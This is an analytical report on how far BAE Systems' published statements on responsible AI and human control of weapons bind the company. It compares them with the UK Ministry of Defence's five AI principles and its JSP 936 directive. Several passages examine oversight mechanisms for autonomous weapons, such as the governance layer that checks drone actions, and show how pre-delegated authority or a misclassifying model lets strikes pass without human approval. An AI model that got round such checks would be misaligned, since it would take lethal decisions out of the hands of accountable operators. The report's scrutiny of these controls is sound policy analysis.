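# BAE Systems' public statements on responsible AI, and how far they bind the company

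## BAE Systems and where AI appears in its company rules

BAE Systems plc is a British defence, aerospace and security company, and the largest defence company in the United Kingdom. It builds combat aircraft, submarines, warships, armoured vehicles, artillery, munitions and military electronics, and some of these products now contain artificial intelligence. BAE says publicly that it develops AI responsibly and that a person should stay "in the loop" when lethal force is involved. How much such a statement matters depends partly on where the company has put it, since a rule that employees can be dismissed for breaking is much stronger than a sentence on a web page.

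According to BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025*, the company had sales of £30.7 billion in 2025 and employed 111,400 people in more than 40 countries. Nearly half of them work in Britain, but the United States is the biggest market, with 43% of sales against Britain's 27%. Defence work made up 96% of sales. The American, British, Saudi and Australian governments and their agencies accounted for 73% of revenue. One of these customers, Britain's Ministry of Defence, published five ethical principles for AI in 2022.

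### AI and autonomy in the products

An AI-enabled system is any platform, process or product that includes AI. Autonomy is a system's ability to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. The two often go together, and BAE describes AI as integral to its work on autonomy, but either can occur alone. For example, BAE and two British universities used AI-assisted tools to help engineers design more efficient ship hulls, a project that involved no self-steering vessels.

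Debates about autonomous weapons focus on the role of the human operator, who is usually described as in, on or out of the loop. A banking app that pays a household's electricity bill can illustrate all three. If the app waits for the customer to press "approve", the customer is in the loop, because the system cannot act without a person's consent. If the app pays on the due date unless the customer sees a notice and cancels, the customer is on the loop, because the system acts by itself while the customer watches and can intervene. If the app pays and the customer finds out from the monthly statement, the customer is out of the loop.

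These labels describe single actions, and several can apply to one machine at once. Saying that a system "has a human in the loop" is therefore unclear unless the action is specified. BAE's Nautomate, for example, is an autonomy system for uncrewed vessels that works on boats from different makers. In a demonstration that BAE Systems reported for 2025, it controlled another manufacturer's boat, the P38, as it chased a target vessel. The boat ran the pursuit autonomously and needed an operator only to authorise live firing, so a person was in the loop for the shot but at most on the loop for the chase.

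In 2025 BAE also demonstrated drones that operators command through large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An operator with little training can give an order in ordinary language, and the drone can use generative AI to reconfigure itself for an unplanned task, such as search and rescue or spotting particular enemy activities. BAE says the system maintains "appropriate operator oversight", but does not explain what makes oversight appropriate, or whether the operator approves each action or only watches. With Nautomate, by contrast, there is an identifiable point at which the machine has to wait.

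A third product, BAE's ARCHER, shows how little a person in the loop may have to do. ARCHER is a mobile artillery gun that calculates its own firing solution when it receives a fire mission and can then fire at the push of a button. BAE presents it as digitally enabled artillery and does not call it AI. But a soldier who presses that button meets the definition of a human in the loop, even if the soldier could not have checked the calculation.

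BAE's ambitions for autonomy go beyond these examples. It is developing an extra-large autonomous underwater vessel, Herne, and working with the American company Forterra on a self-driving version of an armoured vehicle. It has also established a common autonomy and control architecture so that its own platforms and those of other companies can work together.

### What standing each kind of text has

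The policies of the Operational Framework, BAE Systems' internal rulebook, form the top tier of the company's published texts. The board agrees the Framework every year, and every entity that BAE wholly owns must follow it. The leaders of each business and function assess their own part's compliance twice a year, and internal auditors run separate reviews. *Our Code of Conduct*, whose sixth version dates from 2024, belongs to this top tier and binds all employees and directors. A breach can lead to anything from extra training to dismissal without notice. BAE dismissed 398 people in 2025 for reasons relating to unethical behaviour.

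These rules do not apply in full to every part of BAE. BAE runs its American businesses through a subsidiary, BAE Systems, Inc., under a Special Security Agreement with the US government. The subsidiary follows the Operational Framework except where the Framework conflicts with that agreement or with American national security interests. Joint ventures that BAE controls must keep standards "substantially equivalent" to the Code, but BAE only encourages its other joint ventures to do so. The missile maker MBDA, of which BAE owns 37.5%, is in the second group. BAE also does not wholly own Edgewing, the venture with Italian and Japanese partners that is designing a new combat aircraft. BAE's mandatory rules do not automatically apply to either company, although one would expect missiles and future fighters to raise the hardest questions about autonomy.

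Directors answer for BAE Systems' Annual Report, and the Companies Act 2006 requires parts of it, including the statement on non-financial matters. The report describes for shareholders what the company does and how the board oversees it, but does not set rules for what engineers build. The *Human Rights Statement 2026* (2026) similarly describes the company's approach and refers readers to the Code and the policies for their duties.

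The web pages of individual business units rank below these, but they at least represent part of the company. Articles that executives publish under their own names rank lowest, because they may reflect only the author's views. Most of what BAE has published about responsible AI is in these two categories. The Code applies to them in one indirect way, by requiring employees to make sure that non-financial information "is accurate and is not misleading". A false claim about BAE's AI could therefore break the Code, even though making the claim doesn't create a company rule.

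### What the Code and the related policies cover

The 72-page Code does not mention AI or autonomy, but several of its general rules apply to AI-enabled systems. The most important rule concerns products, which BAE Systems defines as any goods or services that it develops or trades, expressly including software. AI that BAE sells, whether inside a vehicle or as a program, is therefore a product under the Code. Employees must ensure that products conform to their design and meet the level of safety and quality "agreed with the customer". They must also follow the designated process for each task and speak up at once if they are concerned about a product's safety.

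The Code's rules on products take their standard from the contract, so what they forbid depends on what the customer orders. Suppose a navy orders a patrol boat that must not fire until an operator approves. An employee who knowingly delivered software without that lock would be breaking the Code, even though the Code has no passage about weapons that fire themselves. If another customer orders a boat that selects and fires on targets without an operator, the rules on products do not forbid it. Any obstacle would have to come from elsewhere, such as export law or the company's own decision not to sell.

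Some failures of AI fit well within product safety as BAE Systems describes it. A company fact sheet describes product safety as work to remove hazards, or to reduce the risk of unintentional harm to people, property and the environment. It covers products in their intended use and in other uses that the company could reasonably foresee. If a recognition system mistook an ambulance for a military truck and a weapon struck it, the harm would be unintentional and engineers could have foreseen the mistake. A safety process that properly covered AI would include checks for such errors before delivery.

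But the definition of product safety leaves out the harm a weapon is meant to do, so it does not address whether a machine may decide to kill its intended target. A weapon could pass every safety review and hit only the targets its user wanted, without anyone approving the shot. Product safety is the part of BAE's rules that fits AI best, but it does not cover the company's best-known assurance about AI, which concerns having a human in the loop.

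That assurance might also be expected in BAE Systems' human rights statement. The 2026 statement commits the company to respecting human rights in activities under the group's "full, direct control". This covers BAE's factories, staff and choice of suppliers, but it is hard to read that as covering what an air force does with a drone after delivery. The statement's section on products deals with export licences, internal controls over what BAE sells and to whom, and product safety, again in the sense of unintentional harm. It does not mention AI.

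BAE Systems' *Human Rights Statement 2025* (2025) named two documents that guided the company's choice of business, the Product Trading Policy and the Responsible Trading Principles. The 2026 statement names neither and keeps only the general reference to internal controls. The *Annual Report 2025* does list the Product Trading Policy among the policies that govern respect for human rights. But readers can no longer learn from the newer statement which rule BAE applies when it decides whether to pursue a sale, such as a sale of the imagined self-firing boat.

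BAE's rules for suppliers also matter, because it buys some of its autonomy technology from other companies and is exploring AI additions to a naval combat management system with small British firms. It shares a Supplier Code of Conduct with all its direct suppliers, which numbered more than 22,000 in 2025. BAE says the code covers labour standards, business practices and wider topics, and sets out the human rights principles it expects suppliers to follow. In 2025 BAE checked how far suppliers accounting for more than 31% of its spending had adopted the code. Neither the Annual Report nor the 2026 Human Rights Statement mentions AI in its description of the code's expectations for suppliers.

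### AI in the Annual Report

The *Annual Report 2025* presents AI mainly as something BAE sells or uses. The chair, Cressida Hogg, writes in her letter to shareholders that BAE's products must be "fit for the future" as the impact of AI grows. The pages on technology investment describe the boat, the drones and the ship hulls. They also include two remarks about human control, one on the operator who authorised the P38's firing and one on the oversight of drones that run on language models. Both remarks describe particular demonstrations and do not commit BAE to building later systems in the same way.

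The pages on ethics and compliance cover corruption, the Code, the ethics helpline, suppliers and human rights, but not AI. BAE also does not name AI in any of its ten principal risks, which range from government defence budgets to climate change. The entry on safety covers design defects and cyber-attacks that seize control of a product, and an AI failure could fall under either. A company can also manage a risk without listing it separately. But the omission leaves shareholders with no account of how BAE controls the risks peculiar to AI, such as a system that works well in trials but badly in untested conditions.

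The board also disbanded its Innovation and Technology Committee, which oversaw how BAE applied science and engineering, on 17 February 2026. The committee had met twice in 2025, once to visit MBDA and once to study how the company manages projects over their lifetime. Hogg says the board made the change because technology has become important enough for all the directors to discuss regularly. Ewan Kirk, the committee's former chair, will continue to help set the agenda for those discussions. The change may well give AI more of the directors' time, but it leaves no committee with technology as its main task. The Environmental, Social and Governance Committee, which oversees human rights and safety, did not list AI among its work for 2025.

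### Whether BAE has a group-wide AI policy

BAE Systems' Code of Conduct, its 2026 Human Rights Statement and the Annual Report's list of policies that govern the company's conduct contain no group-wide set of AI principles and mention no separate policy on AI.

BAE Systems may still have internal rules on AI, either in a policy that the Code, the Annual Report and the website do not name, or in a few paragraphs of the Engineering Policy. The Code links to 29 group policies, but every link leads to the company's intranet, which outsiders cannot access. The file numbers of those policies run up to 40 with gaps, so the Code probably does not name them all. For example, it omits the Risk Management policy, which is mandatory across the group. The list in the Annual Report is also incomplete, since it leaves out the Engineering, Quality and Product Safety policies. The company's website summarises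 only "certain key" policy requirements.

BAE Systems is more open about cyber security than about AI, though cyber security is at least as sensitive, so secrecy about weapons does not fully explain the gap. In a fact sheet, BAE names the two group-level policies that cover cyber security, says that sectors and group functions review compliance every six months, and describes a Cyber Security Board that meets quarterly. None of these details would help an attacker, and BAE could publish the same facts about AI (which policy applies, who checks it and how often) without revealing how any weapon works.

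## What BAE says about responsible AI

Without a published group-wide policy on AI, the closest thing BAE has to a general rule on lethal force is one sentence from 2020.

### The human-in-the-loop sentence

Writing as BAE's Technology Director in *Opportunities in autonomy*, Dave Short (2020) said that in the defence industry "our position is" that uncrewed systems have obvious benefits, but that "there should always be a 'human in the loop'" for "key decisions, including the use of lethal force". The article appeared on the company's website on 7 December and promoted a Royal Academy of Engineering debate between Short and Paul Newman, the founder of the self-driving software company Oxbotica.

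Taken literally, this rules out any weapon that fires unless someone stops it. A gun that gave its operator ten seconds to cancel firing would only have a human on the loop. But Short does not say which decisions are key, apart from the use of lethal force. "Our" could also mean either BAE or the whole defence industry. BAE is the more natural reading on a BAE website, although Short cites no policy or board decision.

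Most of the article is about how people could come to trust autonomous systems. Short starts with deterministic systems, in which a given input always leads to the same action. An airbag is one, because it inflates whenever its sensors detect a crash. A self-driving car is non-deterministic in his sense, because it has to handle situations that its designers could not define in advance. That makes it hard to prove that the car will be safe in all of them. (Strictly, the car's software might give the same answer every time it received identical inputs. The trouble is that engineers cannot test every input a street might supply.)

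Short points out that people are non-deterministic too, and they already drive cars, fly planes and look after children. Nobody can inspect a pilot's brain to see exactly why she made a decision, so we rely on her certified training and past performance, and add safeguards. Short thinks autonomous systems can earn trust in the same way if developers collect clear enough data. He notes that accidents caused by human drivers kill well over a million people a year, and he is confident that autonomy will eventually reduce that number.

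The comparison holds where it concerns evidence. A long record of safe operation is a good reason to trust something whose workings nobody fully understands, and a fleet of cars can build that record faster than any one driver.

It fails where a past record no longer predicts future behaviour. A driving test samples only a few skills, but examiners can assume a lot of common sense in a person that they can't assume in a machine. A record also applies to only one version of the software, and BAE wants to change versions quickly. Robert Merryweather, BAE's Group Technology Director, wrote in *How could autonomy generate greater combat mass?* (2026) that engineers can update the AI "brain" separately from a platform's core safety systems, much as pilot training is separate from certifying an aircraft. But an updated model can lose abilities that the old one had, which rarely happens to a pilot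 who takes a new course. War also supplies less data than traffic does, and the enemy will try to fool the system. Short concedes that there are "some differences" in how AI makes decisions, but does not discuss them.

The argument from trust also doesn't support Short's own rule on lethal force. If a good record were enough, a targeting system that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would not need a soldier to approve its shots. A rule that a human should *always* decide needs some other basis, such as the view that somebody must answer for a killing. A court martial can try a soldier, but not software, for an unlawful shot. Short calls the ethics of autonomy "vital", but he gives no such basis in his article.

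### What BAE has promised about its armed boats

BAE has made a narrower and firmer promise about one product. In a press release on an armed uncrewed boat, the company stated that there "will always be a highly-trained operator in the loop", who makes the final decision on "engagement and targeting". This is stronger than Short's sentence because BAE used "will" instead of "should" and specified the decisions. The boat can still position itself in relation to a potential threat without anyone's approval. In a later release about the same type of boat, the P24, BAE dropped the words "in the loop" but kept the operator's final decision, so the meaning did not change.

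Live firing from the P38, the boat running Nautomate, shows in more detail how BAE divides the work between operator and system. In *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat*, Fatima Bahtic (2026) reported that the operator identified the target as a threat before authorising the engagement. The system then controlled the gun and fired from about a kilometre away, with permission to shoot only at that target. According to BAE, it scored direct hits at that distance and used less ammunition than a former Royal Marine firing manually, who had to approach to about 500 metres for comparable results.

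The operator chose whom to shoot at and the machine did the shooting. According to BAE's figures, the machine shot better than the marine. This clear division of roles fits the 2020 sentence.

### James's seven considerations

BAE's digital business, now named Digital Intelligence and formerly Applied Intelligence, has produced most of the company's writing on AI ethics. Mivy James (2021), in *Seven ethical considerations for artificial intelligence*, published the longest list on 19 October 2021, as the unit's Digital Transformation Director. In brief, the seven are:

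1. Ask whether AI should do a job as well as whether it can, because of the effects on the workforce.
2. Consider how far people will tolerate mistakes by machines.
3. Quantify the risk of different levels of automation, and people's comfort with them, in each scenario.
4. Improve standards for sharing data, to raise public confidence.
5. Be confident about the quality and origin of the data.
6. Know how to expand an innovation across a large organisation securely.
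7. Do not tolerate bias in the machine.

James writes mainly about government data and office work. She offers the list as advice, and none of it commits BAE to anything. She suggests that several entirely separate machines could check one another's conclusions, like a jury, and says that diverse teams and training data are essential for avoiding bias.

Her third consideration is the most relevant to weapons. If the need for automation is low and the impact of an error is high, James says, "don't do it". If the need is high, she thinks people should accept more risk. Her example is an automated response to a hypersonic missile, which flies at over five times the speed of sound. There may be no time for anyone to approve that response. This could be consistent with Short's sentence, since shooting down a missile need not kill anybody and so may not count as lethal force. But whether to fire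 a ship's or a city's defences looks like a key decision, and an automated system that shot down an airliner it mistook for a missile would be using lethal force.

James ends by arguing that ethics can be a military advantage. She says opponents who care less about bias and mistakes will end up worse off. This is plausible for accuracy, because a system that misidentifies vehicles is a bad weapon as well as an unethical one. The argument is weaker for human approval, which takes time, so an opponent who skips that step may fire first.

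### "AI with purpose"

BAE Systems' Digital Intelligence unit now groups its work under the slogan "AI with purpose". On an undated web page of that title, the unit's Chief Digital Officer, James Hatch, introduces nine "foundations": trusted data; models that staff can trace and monitor throughout their life; synthetic data and privacy; secure infrastructure that can grow; continuous testing and risk management; human-AI teaming; built-in governance; secure supply chains; and skilled teams with expert oversight. Most of these describe competent engineering that a non-military customer, such as a bank, could also buy.

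The foundation on teaming is the one that resembles an ethical commitment. In it, BAE offers "clear, explainable AI that supports decisions — not replaces them". This can't apply to every decision, because further down the page BAE advertises AI-enabled drones with "autonomous capability at the edge", meaning that the computing happens on the drone itself, and a drone that steers itself has replaced some of a pilot's decisions. If it did apply to every decision, it would be stricter than keeping a human in the loop, because a person would have to make each decision rather than approve a machine's choice. The governance foundation is similarly loose, because BAE promises alignment with "ethical principles" from day one but does not name them.

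BAE Systems' slogan "AI with purpose" is mostly about customers. *AI – both a risk and an opportunity?*, an article from BAE Systems Digital Intelligence, defines it as enabling customers to apply AI "carefully, purposefully and effectively". The article says that trust requires fairness and accountability. It also promotes the company's paid AI Assessment Service, which examines the security of clients' AI and how well their organisations manage it.

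In *Purposeful AI matters now more than ever* (24 March 2026), Henry Tse, the unit's Head of Global Products, gave the slogan a little more content. He says that before designing anything, his colleagues ask whether AI is relevant to the outcome and can improve it. That is a useful discipline, but it doesn't address James's question of whether anyone should use AI at all. A very effective autonomous weapon would pass Tse's test. He also compares AI to "another person on the team", whom colleagues must understand, manage and train, which is close to Short's argument and has the same weaknesses.

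Nick Sinnott, the unit's Head of Technology Strategy and Innovation, is more direct about limits in *How 'safe and responsible' AI can boost the UK defence sector*, an undated sponsored article from Business and Industry. He says people are happy to trust machines with simple, low-risk decisions, but that "in critical spaces, there are decisions we don't want a machine to make", though he does not say which. He also admits that BAE "must bolster safety assurance around AI" and cannot do so alone.

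David Henstock, the unit's Chief Data Scientist, comes nearest to restating the 2020 position. In *Pioneering AI in defence* (Henstock, 2026), he wrote on 28 May that "human control remains a core principle" and that operators must be trained and "empowered to override AI outputs". This is a weaker safeguard than requiring operators to approve a system's actions, since the operator with ten seconds to cancel the gun could override it. Henstock adds that ethical adoption "can't be static" and must evolve with the threat and "the tempo of operations". He may only mean that safeguards should keep up with new dangers, but faster operations are the usual reason for taking the human out of the loop, and he does not say that human approval for lethal force must stay. He presents these views as his own, and advises building on existing guidance from the Ministry of Defence and others instead of inventing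 new rules.

### The drone team that stops

The most detailed account of how BAE would keep AI under control is BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box*, published on 10 September 2026. In it, Merryweather argues that military autonomy needs several kinds of reasoning under one set of rules, as a human brain and a chain of command do. He illustrates this with an imaginary team of drones searching for mobile air-defence systems that threaten a brigade's advance.

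A human operator sets the task, which is to identify threats in a given area, recommend the safest opportunity to neutralise them and position drones in readiness. The operator does not steer each drone. The software handles what follows, at different speeds:

- Reflexes take almost no time, and include avoiding a collision or obeying an urgent human command.
- Tactical reasoning deals with events as they come up. If a radio detects an unfamiliar transmission, one drone moves to improve reception while another goes to look.
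- Deeper reasoning keeps re-planning the whole mission, balancing endurance, sensor coverage, communications and the drones available.

The team finds its target, works out the safest route, selects a drone for the strike and calculates the probability of success. It then stops because, in Merryweather's words, "it knew the next decision wasn't its own to make".

In the mechanism he describes, a separate "governance" layer checks every proposed action before the drones carry it out. It compares the action with defined constraints: the rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies, geofences (electronic boundaries on where the drones may go) and other operational limits. If a strike needs authorisation and nobody has given it, the strike fails the check and the drones wait.

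Merryweather specifies that this layer is deterministic. In Short's terms, BAE would be putting a system like an airbag around one like a self-driving car. Engineers can predict how the checker will treat any plan, even though they cannot predict every plan the AI will propose. This works well for a geofence, where the checker only has to compare coordinates with a boundary. Rules of engagement are harder to check. Suppose they permit strikes on missile launchers and forbid strikes on ambulances. The checker then needs input identifying which of the two is on camera. If that input comes from an AI model that mistakes an ambulance for a launcher, the checker will approve the strike even when it works exactly as designed.

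BAE already sells a simpler version of this separation. Its brochure *Nautomate® Intelligent autonomous control system* lists an emergency stop, geofencing and a protocol for lost communications, all physically separate from the rest of the system. BAE says the separation lets it upgrade capabilities without repeating the safety assurance. That makes sense for an emergency stop, which should work whatever software the system is running, but it would be a poor argument for skipping new tests of target recognition, because an upgrade there could change whom a weapon hits.

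In the story, the drone team keeps a human in the loop in the 2020 sense, because the drones cannot strike until a person approves. But the design would work just as well without that pause. Merryweather says the system has "permission to operate within a clearly defined boundary", and he does not say that the boundary must always exclude the decision to strike. If a commander authorised strikes on any air-defence vehicle inside a ten-kilometre square before noon, the governance layer would run the same checks, find the authorisation and let the drones attack. The drones would have stayed within their delegated authority, yet nobody would have approved the particular strike. Real chains of command delegate this way, since a general does not approve every shot a soldier fires.

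The pause also comes after the software has found the target, picked the route and the weapon, and estimated the odds. In the P38 trial, by contrast, a person identified the threat. An operator who sees only a recommendation and a percentage may have little independent information to check them against. Merryweather does not discuss what the operator sees, how long the operator has to decide, or what the drones do if jamming cuts the link while they wait.

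### The chief executive, the American business and Parliament

Charles Woodburn, BAE's chief executive, has talked about autonomy mainly as a market and a military necessity. In July 2026 BAE unveiled Brontanax, an uncrewed fighter meant to fly alongside piloted aircraft. Sarah Young (2026) reported in *UK's BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with 'Brontanax'* that the company had invested hundreds of millions of pounds in it without the usual government co-funding. "We've put our money where our mouth is," Woodburn told her, adding that he hoped for a British order and that buyers in Europe and the Middle East might follow. In a BBC interview that month, he urged Britain to adapt its spending to drone warfare, according to a business group's summary, AGCC's *BAE boss urges government to embrace autonomy amid threat of war*. Neither report includes a remark from him on human control.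 BAE's product page says that a Typhoon pilot or mission commander "can operate" Brontanax from range, but that wording does not require anyone to approve the aircraft's shots.

ExecutiveBiz's *BAE's Paul Lewis on Issues to Address* (2020) summarises a commentary that Lewis published in September 2020, three months before the article by Short, his British colleague. Lewis was director of ethics and business conduct for the intelligence and security sector of BAE Systems, Inc., the company's US subsidiary. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI, and Lewis wanted its AI centre to clarify vague terms such as "appropriate" and "unintended bias". He also asked it to settle the scope of human control in military uses and of human accountability for decisions. These are good questions, and they also apply to Short's sentence about "key decisions".

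BAE also sent written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapons. Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser who sat on BAE's board, mentioned it when he appeared on 8 June 2023 but made clear he was not speaking for the company. According to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said that humans would set the rules of engagement and decide when to use autonomous systems, but that "once engaged, the systems will be autonomous". He thought people could not deal directly with a swarm of hypersonic drones, but he wanted "much closer human control" over attacks. This distinction between defence and attack would resolve the conflict between James's missile example and Short's "always", but it is a former official's view, and none of the BAE articles adopts it.

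The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee questioned companies about defence AI on 27 February 2024. The witnesses listed in its *Oral evidence* (2024) came from Lockheed Martin, Leonardo, Anduril, Palantir and Faculty. None came from BAE, so members could not ask the company that day what its statements on responsible AI meant.

### Promises, descriptions and opinions

How BAE could fall short of these statements depends on what kind they are. The company can break a promise about conduct. A description of engineering practice can be false, or become outdated when the design changes. An opinion binds nobody, and its author can change it at any time.

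| Statement | Kind | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Short, human in the loop | Promise, worded as a "position" | "Key decisions"; whose position it is |
| BAE Systems, armed boat | Promise about one product | What the operator must know before deciding |
| BAE Systems, AI that supports decisions | Sales promise | Which decisions; which ethical principles |
| Tse, asking if AI is relevant | Description | Whether ethical doubts can stop a project |
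| BAE Systems, drone team | Description of a design | Who sets the limits; whether approval can come in advance |
| Bahtic, P38 trial | Description of one event | Whether later systems will work the same way |
| James, seven considerations | Opinion | How much risk is tolerable |
| Business and Industry, Sinnott's remarks | Opinion | Which decisions machines should not make |
| Henstock, human control | Opinion | How far control may "evolve" |

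Only Short's sentence is both a promise and general enough to cover all of BAE's weapons, but it depends on what counts as a key decision, which he never defines. In the drone team example, if the only key decision is the final order to strike, one press of a button satisfies the rule. If identifying a vehicle as an enemy launcher is also a key decision, someone has to check the identification as well, and the drones would need to stop sooner.

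## The Ministry of Defence's five principles compared with BAE's wording

The Ministry of Defence, BAE's main British customer, sets a looser standard for human control of weapons than Short's 2020 sentence does. The standard appears in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement that also contains the ministry's five ethical principles for AI.

### The 2022 policy

The ministry wrote the policy to speed up its use of AI as well as to control it. It wants to "enable – rather than constrain" AI projects, and encourages teams to explore ambitious ideas instead of rejecting them early. It compares AI to electricity on a warship. Planners decide what the ship is for without first debating whether a ship with electricity on board can be safe, and engineers deal with the electrical hazards during design, manufacture and use. The ministry thinks limits set on AI at the start would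 be arbitrary and soon out of date.

The comparison of AI to electricity works for stock-control software but less well for weapons. Engineers have had more than a century to learn how electrical systems fail, and AI, unlike electricity, can be used to choose targets. The ministry accepts that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly. It also says that it might sometimes be unethical *not* to use AI.

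The five principles cover everything from office software to weapons:

1. Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. Those people include "targets of military action".
2. Responsibility: people must be accountable for what a system does, and the means of human control must be clear.
3. Understanding: the relevant people must understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role, and designers must build in ways to make that possible.
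4. Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must work to reduce unintended bias and harm, including when a system learns or moves to a new use.
5. Reliability: systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The principles of responsibility and understanding concern companies such as BAE as well as the ministry. The ministry wants clear responsibility for every element of a system, even when the elements come from several suppliers, and says that some of this responsibility may fall to third parties that build or integrate the system. It also says that understanding must extend to commercial suppliers. If BAE fitted a small firm's recognition software to an armed boat, and the boat mistook a fishing vessel for a threat, the policy implies that the ministry should have settled before deployment what the software firm, BAE and the navy would each be responsible for. But the ministry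 addressed the principles to its own teams, so they don't by themselves bind BAE.

### BAE's seat on the advisory panel

Professor Nick Colosimo, a BAE technologist, sat on the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which advised the ministry on the principles. The panel also included Richard Moyes, managing director of Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article that requires legal reviews of new weapons. The other members came mainly from universities, the ministry and the armed forces. The panel met three times before the policy came out. The ministry also consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months.

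The panel had no decision-making power and took no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of BAE's best-known assurance. Colosimo's membership does not show that he changed the principles or that BAE adopted them. He and Moyes attended the panel's eleventh meeting in December 2025, but the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) summarise the discussion without attributing points to individual members.

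### How BAE's wording compares

The table compares each principle with the closest BAE wording. It splits human-centricity in two because the comparison gives a different result for targets. A match means that BAE has said the same thing in substance, regardless of the text's status.

| Principle | Closest BAE wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity, for staff and bystanders | James on effects on the workforce; product safety rules on unintentional harm | Partial match |
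| Human-centricity, for targets | None | No match |
| Responsibility | Short's human in the loop; the armed boat operator's final decision | Partial match |
| Understanding | "Clear, explainable AI"; Henstock on trained operators | Match |
| Bias and harm mitigation | James on not tolerating bias; product safety rules | Match |
| Reliability | Continuous testing, risk management and secure infrastructure | Match |

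None of these BAE statements discusses obligations to the people an AI-enabled system targets. Short's sentence protects them indirectly, because a person who has to approve lethal force can refuse. The product safety rules protect people from unintended harm. But neither includes targets among the affected people whom engineers should consider.

This could matter to a soldier who is trying to surrender. The law of war forbids attacking him, but software that had learned only to find armed people in uniform might still select him as a target. A ministry team that applies human-centricity has to count enemy soldiers among the people affected, so it has a reason to ask whether the software can recognise a surrender. A BAE engineer might ask the same question under product safety, but the company's published wording would not prompt it. The ministry asks only that effects on people be as positive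 as possible "while taking account of military necessity", so the principle does not prevent lawful attacks.

On responsibility, BAE says more about control than about accountability. It does not say who would answer for a wrong decision, or how BAE and its customer would divide the blame.

BAE's wording is closest to the ministry's principles on understanding, bias and reliability, although James's advice was not mainly about weapons. Any buyer wants AI that is understandable, unbiased and reliable, but customers have less commercial reason to ask how it affects enemy soldiers.

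### A ship under missile attack

The Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" whenever a system identifies, selects and attacks targets. Live supervision or limits that people set in advance can meet this standard. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react.

A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a ship that detected one 20 kilometres away would have about 12 seconds before impact and would need to fire well before then. Several missiles at once would leave even less time for each decision. The captain could exercise control by setting limits in advance, for example by letting the system fire only at very fast objects heading for the ship, within a certain area and for the next hour. Under the ministry's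 standard, those limits can count as human involvement.

Under Short's sentence, read strictly, they cannot, because nobody would approve the particular shot.

Older naval defences raise a similar problem. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, cited Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, as a weapon with autonomous features that a human operator still controls. Breeze warned that complying with the law of war gets harder as autonomy increases.

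BAE could reconcile the two standards in a few ways. It could say that shooting at a missile is not lethal force, but opening fire would still be a key decision. It could count switching the system on as approval of every shot that follows. That would solve the ship's problem, but it would also let an operator approve an hour of unsupervised attacks on vehicles, and "in the loop" would mean little more than the ministry's standard. BAE could also treat the sentence as a 2020 opinion it no longer holds, in which case it should say so.

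The best solution is probably an explicit exception for defence against incoming missiles, following Lord Sedwill's distinction between defence and attack. BAE would need to define the exception narrowly, because a ship's system that fired back at the aircraft that launched the missile would also be defending the ship, but it would kill people without anyone's approval.

The ministry's flexibility also affects its promise about autonomous weapons. It says that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, and does not intend to develop any. Letting Merryweather's imaginary drones attack vehicles inside a square that a commander had approved in advance would break Short's rule, but it would not break the ministry's promise if the ministry judged those limits appropriate.

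### How the principles became duties

In November 2024 the principles became procedures for ministry staff in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. A team buying an armed autonomous boat, for example, must:

- identify everyone the AI affects, including targets, and assess the effects on each group;
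- state where human involvement occurs and who is accountable, for every agreed use;
- assess the ethical risks at the outset, and again after any change that could alter them;
- test the boat across its intended operating conditions, including realistic edge cases;
- halt development or use safely if the ethical risks become unacceptable.

After an update, the team must test the AI's old abilities as well as its new ones, in case it has lost any.

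Who approves a project depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. Individual parts of the ministry, such as the Navy, can approve projects with minor or moderate risks. Projects with major risks go to defence-wide committees, and those with severe or critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that others can audit.

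The ministry calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" and lets teams adapt requirements they cannot meet, if they assess and manage the extra risk. The directive does not list forbidden systems because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does.

JSP 936 does not bind BAE directly, but it affects the company through the ministry's purchasing. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the document as applying mainly to government. Ministry teams must have as much confidence in AI from outside as in their own, and must require suppliers to show they are competent to deliver it. Suppliers must also justify their confidence in any third-party software they use, and the source of the training data must be documented. If the ministry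 writes these demands into a contract, BAE has to meet them or risk breaching it.

Much of BAE's business falls outside the directive. Most of its sales come from other countries, whose governments have no duties under the directive. When British-developed AI goes abroad, including as a defence export, the directive says only that the responsible officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that its use would fit the 2022 policy. Products that BAE develops with its own money can also fall outside it. The duties start when the ministry's requirements lead to the use of AI, so they probably did not govern BAE's early work on Brontanax, though they would apply if the ministry bought it.

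A contract could also include BAE's own limits. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case study to show how disputes can arise when a supplier's restrictions conflict with fast procurement and operational need. If BAE wrote Short's sentence into a sales contract, the navy with 12 seconds to stop a missile might well object.

### What the ministry found in 2025

The Ministry of Defence first reported publicly on this system in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a review that drew on the senior officers' own statements. The review described responsible AI in the ministry as being at a "formative stage". All 17 of the organisations it listed had appointed a senior officer, and over half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority reported they were not yet using AI. The officers agreed that the biggest challenge was finding enough qualified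 people.

The review contains few other figures. The ministry did not publish how many AI systems it had assessed, how many received each risk rating, or whether anyone had halted a project. It concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but outsiders cannot check that without these details. The evidence came from officers reporting on their own organisations, and they had some reason to describe them favourably.

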